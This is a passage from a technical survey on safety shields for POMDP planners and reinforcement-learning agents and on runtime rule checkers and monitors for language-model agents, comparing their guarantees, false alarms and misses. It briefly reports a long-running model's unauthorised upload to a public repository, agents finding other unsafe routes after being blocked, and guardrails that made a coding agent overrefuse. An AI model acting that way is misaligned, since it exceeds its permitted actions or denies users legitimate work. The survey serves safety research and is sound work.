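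In one test in his thesis, Mazzi fitted rules to a planner that ran 32,768 simulations and used them to shield one that ran 8,192 and was nearly four times as fast. This is a sensible way to use a shield in practice, because the fast planner's actions are checked against rules from a slower, more thorough one.

The test also compared ordinary XPOMCP with the active version, which chooses which beliefs to observe. In rocksample, every shielded planner had a higher return than the unshielded one. Planners with shields from the active version had returns 4.5% higher than those with shields from ordinary XPOMCP when both versions used 10 runs of data, and 1.7% higher with 15 runs. With 20 runs, the returns were equal.

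The difference was much larger in velocity regulation. Active selection reached its best return with 10 runs of data, while the ordinary method needed 35. Between 10 and 30 runs, active selection had an advantage of up to 264%. Mazzi attributes this to the template's third condition, whose thresholds are hard to fit from an ordinary trace. So even a sensible template can produce a poor shield if the trace has too few examples near a threshold.

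All of these tests ran in simulators, and the same simulator was used for planning and as the "real" environment. The group's papers from 2021 to 2023 report no trial of the shield on a physical robot, although Mazzi and colleagues note that others have used POMCP successfully in real robot planning. Mazzi's thesis proposes robots that work alongside people as a future application. He adds that rule fitting, now done offline, would then have to happen while the robot is working and respond to people's requests.

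## Shields computed from a model of the environment

An XPOMCP shield takes its thresholds from traces of the planner it is supposed to correct. In the main alternative, which needs no traces, the expert lists the outcomes that must not occur, and a program uses a model of the environment to work out which actions keep the agent away from them. A badly tuned planner can't make this kind of shield more permissive, although an error in the model can.

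### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a requirement in temporal logic and a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action, without probabilities. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

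A program turns the requirement and the model into a safety game. In each turn, the environment picks any event that the model allows, such as an inflow of 2 litres, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the game ever reaches a state that breaks the requirement. To solve the game, the program marks the losing states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, until it finds no more. The remaining states are the winning region. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results stay in that region.

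The game for the tank has 602 states, and the shield computed from it enforces two limits that nobody had to work out in advance. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. From 94 litres, the tank could therefore reach the forbidden 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

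If the model includes everything the environment can do, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, breaks the requirement. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only when, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation. The guarantee no longer holds if something happens that the model excludes, such as an inflow of 3 litres in one second.

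The game treats the environment as an opponent, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with an even chance. In many problems, this leaves the agent with very few permitted actions or none.

### Actions nearly as safe as the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, tolerate some danger. For each action a, a model checker computes val(a), the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The smallest of these values in a given state is optval. The shield permits action a when

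δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ at 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ at 0 everything does. (The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the danger, which suggests a difference, but the definition compares a ratio.)

Suppose a warehouse robot near a forklift can wait, turn or go ahead, and the dangers are 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ at 0.5, the left side of the inequality is 0.01 for waiting, 0.015 for turning and 0.05 for going ahead. The right side is 0.02, so the robot may wait or turn. The same δ gives very different limits in other situations:

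| Situation | Wait | Turn | Go ahead | Highest danger permitted | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift nearby | 2% | 3% | 10% | 4% | Wait, turn |
| Robot nearly trapped | 40% | 60% | 90% | 80% | Wait, turn |
| Waiting is perfectly safe | 0% | 0.1% | 5% | 0% | Wait |

The safest action always passes, so the robot always has an allowed action. But the shield allows a 60% danger in the second row and forbids a 0.1% danger in the third. An expert with an acceptable level of risk in mind would probably not choose this behaviour.

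Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, with ghosts whose behaviour they had estimated from observation, and on a warehouse with several forklifts. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, but only from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, but it scored higher with it. In the warehouse, a shield covering the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

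The results with more ghosts are weak because the shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues limited the horizon because errors in an estimated model accumulate over time, and because in the long run the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. A longer horizon would also have required more computation. Even with ten steps, the largest maze took more than 269,000 model-checking runs and about six hours on one processor. They had already removed the dots that Pac-Man collects from the safety model, which cut a typical maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

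### Small permitted risks add up

The value val(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after taking action a, but the shield does not force it to. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster.

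Suppose the limit for the whole run is 20%, and δ is 0.5. Taking the risky action at the first step gives a danger of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, while the safest action gives 10%. Half of 19% is less than 10%, so the shield permits the risky action. It permits the risky action at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes both has a 27.1% chance of disaster, which exceeds the 20% limit.

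Heck and colleagues prove that no general method can provide a shield that always keeps the total risk within the limit and never interferes with a policy that already stays within it. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a model with five states in which no shield does both.

Their argument uses a robot that enters one of two rooms with equal probability and, in either room, can act safely or cause a certain accident. The limit on the probability of an accident is 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets this limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that is reckless in both always has an accident. The shield observes only the room that the robot enters, so it must either permit the reckless action in both rooms, which allows the policy that always has an accident, or block it in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that met the limit.

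Any shield with a limit on total risk must therefore assume something about the situations the agent did not enter. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour in those situations, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield permits both reckless actions and the pessimistic shield permits neither. In their experiments, optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, while pessimistic shields were as strict as shields that never allow the danger to increase.

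They also build shields from a log of the agent's choices. The program starts with the strictest shield and goes through the log, permitting a recorded choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. In the two-room example, the shield permits whichever reckless choice comes first in the log and never permits the other. Unlike in XPOMCP, where recorded behaviour influences how much risk the shield accepts, the log here influences only where the agent may take risks, because the program checks the total risk against the model. However, a reasonably permissive shield can require a very large log.

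### Winning regions for agents that cannot see the state

All of these methods assume that the agent knows its state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) computes shields for agents that have only a belief about their state. The agent must reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a forbidden state with probability 0.

Whether such a requirement can be met depends only on which states have a probability above zero in the belief, a set called the belief support. Even a 0.1% chance of being in a doomed state breaks the requirement. The winning region here is the set of belief supports from which some policy meets the requirement, and the shield permits an action only if every belief support that could result from it lies in this region.

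The program that computes the region needs a model of which states can follow each action and what the agent could observe in them, but it doesn't need the probabilities. The shield would be the same whether a sensor is wrong 5% or 15% of the time, so an engineer can compute it without knowing which rate is correct.

The difficulty is the number of supports, which doubles with each additional state that looks the same to the agent. Twenty such states can form more than a million supports. Junges and colleagues therefore search for simple policies that depend only on the latest observation. When their solver finds one, it stores the supports from which that policy succeeds. Later searches can count reaching a stored support as success, so they can find more complicated policies piece by piece. The method handled models with billions of supports. It may miss part of the winning region, in which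 case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe.

An agent that stays in the region avoids the forbidden states, but it could wander there forever without reaching the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that it will reach the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action in situations that keep recurring.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, used shields while training agents with deep reinforcement learning. The shields kept the agents safe, and could make them learn faster and perform better in the end. The agents also remained safe when the researchers switched the shield off after initial training. POMCP, by contrast, learns nothing from one run to the next, so a planner with a badly chosen c would return to its old mistakes once the shield was removed.

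### What a zero-collision requirement does to velocity regulation

In velocity regulation, a robot driving fast has a 2.8% chance of a collision even in a clear segment. The chance is above zero under every belief, so a shield that blocks every action that could cause a collision never lets the robot drive fast.

It never permits medium speed either. Medium speed is free of risk only in a clear segment, and the robot can never be certain it is in one, because either report can occur at any of the three difficulties. Even a thousand reports of no obstacles would leave the other two difficulties in the belief support. The robot would drive slowly for the whole run, and the planner would have nothing to decide.

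The same requirement has very different effects in the other test problems. In tiger, no number of roars rules out either door, so the agent could only listen. In rocksample, the sensor is exact at the rock, so the robot can confirm that a rock is valuable before sampling it. In the battery problem, a newly recharged robot can always reach the next station, so the requirement only adds some extra recharges.

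Mazzi and colleagues say their shields differ from winning regions mainly in that they can accept an action with a small chance of leading to a forbidden state. They say this allows the shields to handle problems in which risk is unavoidable. In velocity regulation the risk is avoidable, but avoiding it means giving up most of the reward.

The ratio test of Jansen and colleagues would not help, even if someone extended it to beliefs. Slow driving has a danger of zero, so any δ above zero rules out every speed that carries a risk. A shield that permits actions up to 5 percentage points more dangerous than the safest one would work better. Since the robot can drive slowly for the rest of the run, the danger of one fast move equals its action risk, so this shield would impose the 5% limit on action risk that Mazzi and colleagues wanted. Heck and colleagues include an additive shield of this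 kind in their experiments.

### Winning regions inside POMCP

Sheng and colleagues built winning regions into POMCP and compared two ways of computing them. The centralised method works on the whole model. The factored method divides the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building. It solves the room containing the goal first, then treats the safe entrances to that room as goals for the neighbouring rooms. This takes much less computation but can reject safe situations. In one example, a robot just inside a room is safe only because it can go back into the previous room, and the factored method does not consider that route.

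They combined each method with the two ways of filtering described earlier, in which the shield checks either the first action or every simulated action. They tested the four combinations on nine grid problems of three kinds, where the robot had to avoid obstacles, running out of fuel or dangerous rocks. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per decision, and the published figures are averages over ten runs. Computing a winning region could take at most an hour, and the centralised method exceeded that limit in three of the nine problems. These are the results for the largest problem of each kind, with factored shields:

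| Problem | States | Unsafe visits without a shield | Return without a shield | Return, first action checked | Return, all simulated actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No shielded planner visited an unsafe state in any of the nine problems. Reaching the target earns 1,000 points, so the negative returns mean that the robot rarely got there. When the shield checked only the first action, the robot mostly failed at its task in the two larger problems. Checking all simulated actions solved this in refuelling, but in the largest rock problem the return was still only about half the unshielded planner's.

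Sheng and colleagues call the shield's effect on search time negligible. That is fair for most uses, because the average time per decision never exceeded 1.5 seconds. In the largest obstacle problem, however, checking every simulated action more than doubled that time. Some shielded searches in the refuelling problem were faster because the planner had fewer branches to explore.

The guarantee can fail because the shield checks only states that have at least one particle, and ten runs would be unlikely to reveal such a failure. Sheng and colleagues drew 10,000 particles at the start of a run. With that many, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of having none. They acknowledge that the shield can therefore overlook unsafe states, and they recommend a sufficiently large set of particles.

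### Computed and fitted shields compared

| | Safety game | Probabilistic shield | Winning region | XPOMCP shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must supply | Every possible effect of each action | Probabilities of those effects | Possible effects and observations | A rule template, a trace and a simulator |
| What drives the cost | Size of the requirement and the simplified model | States within the horizon | Belief supports, which can grow exponentially with the states | Length of the trace and number of thresholds |
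| If no action is certainly safe | No guarantee is possible | The safest action remains | No guarantee is possible | Actions that fit the rule remain |
| Safety over many steps | Yes, without limit | No limit on total risk | Yes, without limit | Only if the expert's formula looks ahead |

These shields require more knowledge of the environment than POMCP, which needs only a black-box simulator. Running a simulator many times will reveal an action's common effects but may never reveal a rare one, and a winning region computed without that rare effect is not safe. The extra requirement is a serious drawback in problems where someone chose POMCP because no explicit model was available.

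Stating that a robot must not collide is also easier for the expert than writing a template with suitable conditions, and it avoids mistakes such as the "or" in the velocity rule. But someone has to build the model, and an engineer who knows warehouses may not know how. An XPOMCP shield also depends partly on a model, since its limit on collision risk relies on the collision table.

A winning region gives a much stronger guarantee than a fitted rule in problems like battery, where the agent can guarantee safety and still do its task, and where the possible effects are easy to list. In velocity regulation, the agent has to accept some risk, and the direct limit on action risk described earlier requires only the collision table, not a safety game or a trace.

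### When the model is only an estimate

Recent work has tried to make computed shields less dependent on a perfect model and to reduce the computation they require. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall offer a more scalable method. They point out that strict guarantees have often relied on linear programming, which limits the size of the problem.

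Engineers can account for an inexact model by replacing each probability with a range. Suppose they record 100 fast moves in clear segments and count three collisions. The estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A cautious shield compares the upper end with its 5% limit, so it blocks fast driving even in a segment known to be clear. If the engineers record 1,000 moves and 28 collisions, the interval shrinks to roughly 2% to 4%, and the shield can permit fast driving there.

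*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to whole models whose probability ranges come from data. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every choice of probabilities within the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with high confidence, the agent is safe during and after learning. This appears to contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues. The two results are probably compatible because the robust shield restricts whole policies, whereas theirs must allow or block each action without information about what the agent would do elsewhere.

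In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt et al. (2026) update the shield as new data improves the model. Such a shield is strictest at the start, when the model is based on the least data. In experiments, they examine whether the agent stays safe during training, how quickly the shield becomes less conservative, and how often the model needs updating.

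Other researchers start from the agent's imperfect perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises existing POMDP shields for assuming that an agent computes a belief before it acts, and for covering only requirements that must hold with probability 1. The first objection does not apply to POMCP, which always keeps a belief. Velocity regulation illustrates the second problem.

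*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses both risk tolerance and sensor uncertainty. It starts with a shield for an agent that sees the true state. An agent with imperfect perception may take an action only if that shield would permit it with probability at least β under every belief consistent with the model's probability ranges.

In velocity regulation, if the robot knew each segment's difficulty, a 5% risk limit would permit fast driving in clear segments, where the risk is 2.8%, and forbid it in obstructed ones, where the risk is at least 11%. If the robot doesn't know the difficulty, the shield becomes "move fast only when the probability of a clear segment is at least β". This rule has the same form as the first condition that Mazzi and colleagues wrote by hand, but the designer chooses β directly instead of fitting it to a trace.

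The ranges add protection that the fitted rule lacks. In the earlier example of a misjudged sensor, three reports of no obstacles made the robot 94% sure that a segment was clear, but with the correct sensor figure it would have been only 72% sure. If the model's range includes both sensor figures and β is 0.9, the shield blocks fast driving because 72% is below β, while the fitted rule permits it.

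## Written rules for language-model agents

XPOMCP's rules and the shields for hidden states are designed for agents that track which states they might be in. An agent built on a language model does not track these in a form that a rule can use. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes such an agent as a language model, a tool runner that carries out calls to other software, and a runtime that passes text between them. The model reads the request and the results of earlier calls, then writes the next call, which might be a bank transfer, a robot command or a whole program.

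For a language-model agent, a condition such as "p0 is at least 0.91" has nothing to refer to, so rules have to test facts that software can look up, such as whether a payee is on a list of relatives. The actions are also open-ended. The robot in velocity regulation has three speeds, but a model can write a command to delete a file in countless ways. Designers can't list the allowed actions in advance, so a shield has to check each action after the model proposes it. No simulator gives the probability that an action will end badly, so designers either leave out action risk or estimate it from past runs.

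### A trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Their first example covers an assistant that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer that the agent is about to make. The check is a condition, in which "!" means "not". `is_to_family_member` is a short Python function that returns true or false. If a rule has several conditions, all must hold. The last part is the response, where AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action instead, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it try again.

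The verdict is yes or no, with no tolerance or estimate of danger, but the response can vary in severity. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes four tiers of enforcement, so that low-risk calls proceed, unacceptable ones fail and uncertain ones go to a person. In AgentSpec, whoever writes a rule chooses the response for the whole rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on programs, household robots and self-driving cars. They wrote the rules themselves from descriptions of the risks in each test set. For programs, they gave an agent 750 dangerous requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent ran code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%.

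The paper claims that the rules flagged more than 90% of the programs. One can reach that figure (333 of 364, or 91%) by leaving out two categories whose 58 programs turned out not to contain the requested bug. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 of them run because those programs could do no harm. So about 17% of the flags were false alarms, even though every request was meant to be dangerous. The test included no ordinary coding requests, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

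The household test included both safe tasks and dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazards. One rule covered 96 of them by allowing the robot to pour liquid only into objects on a list, such as houseplants. In the driving test, the rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios.

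Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole run took about 10 seconds for the household robot and 25 for the programming agent. Waiting for a user or for the model to reconsider takes longer.

### The same rules on another group's runs

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AgentSpec's expert rules as a baseline, so people who had not written the rules tested them. For programs, the rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 harmless ones. For household robots, they flagged no harmless runs but missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones.

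The household result is far below the perfect score in the original test, perhaps partly because Ma and colleagues defined danger more broadly, to include approaching a hazard without precautions and ignoring the risk of a collision. False alarms for programs would probably be less common in everyday use, because the harmless programs in the test deliberately resembled the dangerous ones. Even so, rules that fit one list of hazards closely may work poorly on another.

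AutoSpec revises such rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. If a rule meant to block destructive commands also stops harmless deletions of temporary files, AutoSpec adds an exception for them. If the rule misses a deletion that uses an unfamiliar Python function, AutoSpec adds a second condition that covers that function. It chooses which facts to add using ILASP, which Mazzi's group used in 2023 to learn whole rules. Labelling a reckless run unsafe makes it an example of what to block, which guards against the main weakness of fitting rules to a planner's behaviour.

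The revised rules caught all the unsafe programs, with two false alarms, and 49 of the 52 unsafe household runs, with four false alarms. Ma and colleagues say they scored the rules on runs not used in the revision. But the household counts cover every unsafe run in the data set, and in both domains the F1 score equals the one they report for the runs used in the revision. The improvement on new runs may therefore be smaller.

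### Estimating danger from recorded runs

A yes-or-no rule often reacts late. If a robot must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, detecting the violation at ten minutes is little help. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of a violation beforehand and intervenes when it becomes too high. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a system with the same design called Pro2Guard, which appears to be ProbGuard's earlier title.

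Experts define the unsafe states and the true-or-false facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on. Each combination of facts is one state of a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A program counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. It adds 1 to the count for every possible move, so that a move missing from the record does not get a probability of zero.

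Here is an invented example with 30 recorded runs, each of which starts with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen:

| Current state | Next state | Count | Probability after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | Stove off, task finished | 28 | 29/38 = 0.763 |
| In the kitchen, stove on | Away, stove on | 8 | 9/38 = 0.237 |
| Away, stove on | Back in the kitchen | 6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
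| Away, stove on | Away too long (unsafe) | 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

Let k be the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state from the kitchen, and a the same probability when the robot is away. The robot can reach the unsafe state from the kitchen only by leaving, so k = 0.237a. When it is away, it either stays too long or returns to the kitchen, where the probability is k again, so a = 0.3 + 0.7k. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.36 and k = 0.085.

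The robot therefore has a 91.5% chance of staying safe while in the kitchen and a 64% chance once it leaves. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. It would act as soon as the robot left if θ were 0.7 or 0.9, but would never act before the violation if θ were 0.5. Without the 1s added to the raw counts, the risk after the robot leaves would be 30% instead of 36%, so the added 1s make a noticeable difference when there are few runs.

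This number is closer to execution risk than to action risk, because it includes everything the agent might do later. It is also valid only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs, so changing the language model would require recording new runs.

The risk estimates also depend on which facts each state records. The paper's stove example records only whether the robot has been away longer than the limit, so the chain gives the same risk to a robot that left nine minutes ago as to one that has just left. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such history can bias the estimates.

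They tested two responses on household tasks. One stops the agent, and the other adds a warning to the model's prompt and lets it continue:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

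Without monitoring, the percentages of completed and unsafe runs add up to 100%, so the completed runs were apparently the safe ones. If so, stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 ended about five in six runs that would have finished safely. A warning at the same threshold prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and reduced completed tasks by one-fifth. This is a much better tradeoff, although the warning left the decision to the model.

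Like AgentSpec's driving tests, ProbGuard's used Apollo, driving software that does not run on a language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, where the longest average warning rose to 38.66 seconds. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, ProbGuard warns only when a violation is more than 70% likely, a far laxer limit than the 5% that Mazzi and colleagues set for one fast move.

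ProbGuard can in principle guarantee that its estimates are within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. That guarantee needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task, but the experiments used 30. Even a 10-point error is large when θ is 0.9, because it equals all the risk that the threshold permits. Speed is not an obstacle, since looking up a stored probability takes under 50 milliseconds for household tasks.

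### Rules that a language model writes

Writing rules by hand takes time, and companies already have policies in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model, to write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and a few examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the dangerous programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules missed about three in ten hazards. (One passage describes the 95.56% as the share of hazards stopped, which would make it a recall.)

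Some rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule protected only the system files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Another, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with whole policy documents. GPT-4o extracts the policies, translates them into temporal logic, splits vague rules into more precise ones and merges duplicates. People can correct the resulting rules, but the method does not require it. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so it checks a purchase, for example, only against rules about purchases.

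When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses language models and other tools to determine facts such as whether the user has confirmed. It then compares taking the action with not taking it. Each option gets a score of e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies, and ShieldAgent rescales the two scores so that they sum to 1. It learns the weights from examples labelled safe or unsafe.

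Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer record without confirmation, and the only relevant rule requires confirmation and has a weight of 2. Deleting breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1, while not deleting satisfies it and scores e² ≈ 7.39. Rescaled to sum to 1, these scores are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. The program permits the action only if this difference is at least ε, a limit the user sets. With ε at −0.2, it blocks the deletion. If the rule's weight were only 0.2, the difference would be −0.10 and the program would permit the deletion.

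These numbers measure how strongly an action conflicts with the weighted rules, although they look like probabilities of harm. They are closer to XPOMCP's distance from a rule than to action risk. A rule with a low weight could still concern a disastrous outcome. The final verdict is again safe or unsafe.

In the paper's main test, ShieldAgent wrongly flagged an average of 4.8% of safe runs. Asking GPT-4o about every rule separately gave false-alarm rates of 15% to 18%, probably because a single mistaken answer was enough to flag a run. If each of 27 independent checks raised a false alarm 0.7% of the time, 17% of safe runs would be flagged. ShieldAgent is slow, however, taking more than 30 seconds per sample.

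Chen and colleagues created the unsafe runs by attacking a web agent until it broke at least one of the extracted rules, so the test can't show whether the extraction missed an important policy. In a separate test, ShieldAgent gave an agent feedback as it worked on six websites and applications. The share of successful tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51% in the weakest case and from 68% to 80.5% in the strongest, so about a fifth to a half of successful tasks still broke it.

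In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas (2026) reviews work published since 2022 and identifies writing specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. For this reason, *Soteria* (2026) adds a step to validate the rules that a language model drafts from documents such as an airline's cancellation policy. The system then reuses the validated rules for every task in that domain.

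### What the agent does after a block

When a shield removes fast driving, POMCP can still choose between two other speeds. A language model whose action is blocked has to come up with another one itself, and may not find an acceptable one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* with two small open models doing airline and retail customer service. Checks intercepted up to 94% of violations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking the policy. After an intervention, they completed at most about 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail cases.

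These results are weaker evidence about coded rules than they seem, because the checker was the same small model as the agent, with the policy in its prompt. The system also accepted the last proposal by default after three rejected attempts, so a rejected action could still go ahead. Dantas cites the study as evidence that agents find other unsafe routes after a block, which is plausible, but a strict shield would not have let rejected actions through.

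Agents recovered much more often in *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests defences for tool-using agents. One defence, Tool-Guard, blocked at least one call in 2.6% of harmless conversations, and 91.7% of all the conversations it interrupted still ended in the correct safe state. Another, PG-Checklist, interrupted 24.7% of harmless conversations, and only 64.6% of all the conversations it interrupted recovered. Some blocks in harmless conversations were justified, because an agent can skip a required confirmation even when the request is harmless, so counting them all as false alarms would overstate the problem.

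*Soteria* tries to make recovery easier by giving the agent a plan that the system has already checked. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent another way to proceed.

*AgentGuard* (2026) learns guardrails from coding agents' abnormal runs, so experts do not have to write each one. In tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the guardrails raised the share of adversarial steps the agent handled correctly from 25.0% to 62.7%. But they lowered the share of harmless tasks it completed from 49% to 42%, and the agent refused too much in 58 of 300 cases.

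The systems report the cost to harmless work in different ways, so the figures below do not rank them:

| System | Source of the rules | Verdict | Cost to harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Experts or a language model | Yes or no | Safe household tasks completed fell by 4 percentage points |
| AutoSpec | Expert rules, revised from labelled runs | Yes or no | 2 false alarms for programs, 4 for household tasks |
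| ProbGuard | Experts define unsafe states; a program estimates the risk | Probability compared with a threshold | From 0% to 100% false alarms on safe drives, depending on the threshold |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o, from policy documents | Weighted score, then yes or no | 4.8% of safe runs flagged |
| AgentGuard | A program, from abnormal runs | Not comparable | Harmless tasks completed fell by 7 percentage points |

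### Rules for a whole sequence of actions

Many dangerous sequences consist of individually acceptable steps. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an outside server. Either step can be routine, but together they may leak the password. As with rule templates, a rule can catch this only if its condition also covers earlier steps. Dantas ranks enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

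OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents that included an unauthorised upload to a public code repository. The company then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user examines it. OpenAI restored limited internal access after testing the new safeguards on replays of earlier incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some that the company judged low in severity.

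## Choosing between auditing and shielding

An engineer with a rule for POMCP can use it to audit recorded decisions, as OpenAI did in its replays, or to shield the robot by blocking actions while it drives. In an audit, the engineer reads the decisions that violate the rule and fixes whatever caused them. Each use depends on assumptions that hold only in some problems.

### What has to be true for blocking to help

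Blocking makes sense when the harm cannot be undone, the rule is reliable enough to act on without a person checking each case, and the agent has a safe alternative.

A robot cannot undo a collision, but many violations do no lasting damage. In the battery problem, for example, an engineer loses little by learning about needless recharges a day later.

Irreversible actions also limit what a shield can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When an assistant proposes a payment, the confirmation does not exist yet, so the shield must either permit a payment that may never be confirmed or also block payments that the assistant would have confirmed. An audit at the end of the day can list the unconfirmed payments.

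The rule for fast driving seems reliable enough to act on, at least for the four moves that the audit flagged at c = 90. Driving fast over a 1.4-metre subsegment earns 2.8 points more than driving slowly, but those moves had a collision risk of 6.8% to 12.9%, an expected loss of 6.8 to 12.9 points. Blocking them in favour of slow driving would have been right, even though most would have ended without a crash.

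A mistaken rule does more damage in a shield than in an audit. An expert who audits with the reversed template described earlier will probably spot the mistake after reading a few flagged actions. A shield with the same rule stops the robot from driving fast on clear paths, and the engineer sees only that the robot is slow.

It is therefore worth auditing a rule before enforcing it. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) compares refusing access requests using only rules that passed a soundness check with using every candidate rule. On one real policy, the rate of wrongly granted requests was 0.158 with the unchecked set and 0.164 with the checked set. The paper considers this almost no benefit given the legitimate requests that the unchecked rules refused, and notes that a study reporting only wrongly granted requests would have favored the unchecked rules. Tests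 of a shield should likewise count the harmless actions it blocks.

A robot that is nearly out of charge between stations has no safe action left. One remedy is to train a backup policy that tries only to avoid unsafe states. *RECREG* (2026) trains one together with the task policy, and its shield uses the backup's action whenever it overrides the task policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such recovery policies are especially useful when the boundary of danger is easier to recognise than the best behaviour. The expert in XPOMCP fits this description well. However, the backup has to take over before the robot leaves the station, because no policy can recharge it between stations.

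### What has to be true for an audit to help

An audit is useful if a person can judge the flagged decisions, someone can repair the faults behind them, and a false alarm wastes only reading time.

Judging a flagged decision is fairly easy in XPOMCP, because the program reports the belief and the action. Long records of language-model agents are harder to judge. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven language models could find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. The best model named the right step 45% of the time, and two newer models tested separately did so 45% to 50% of the time.

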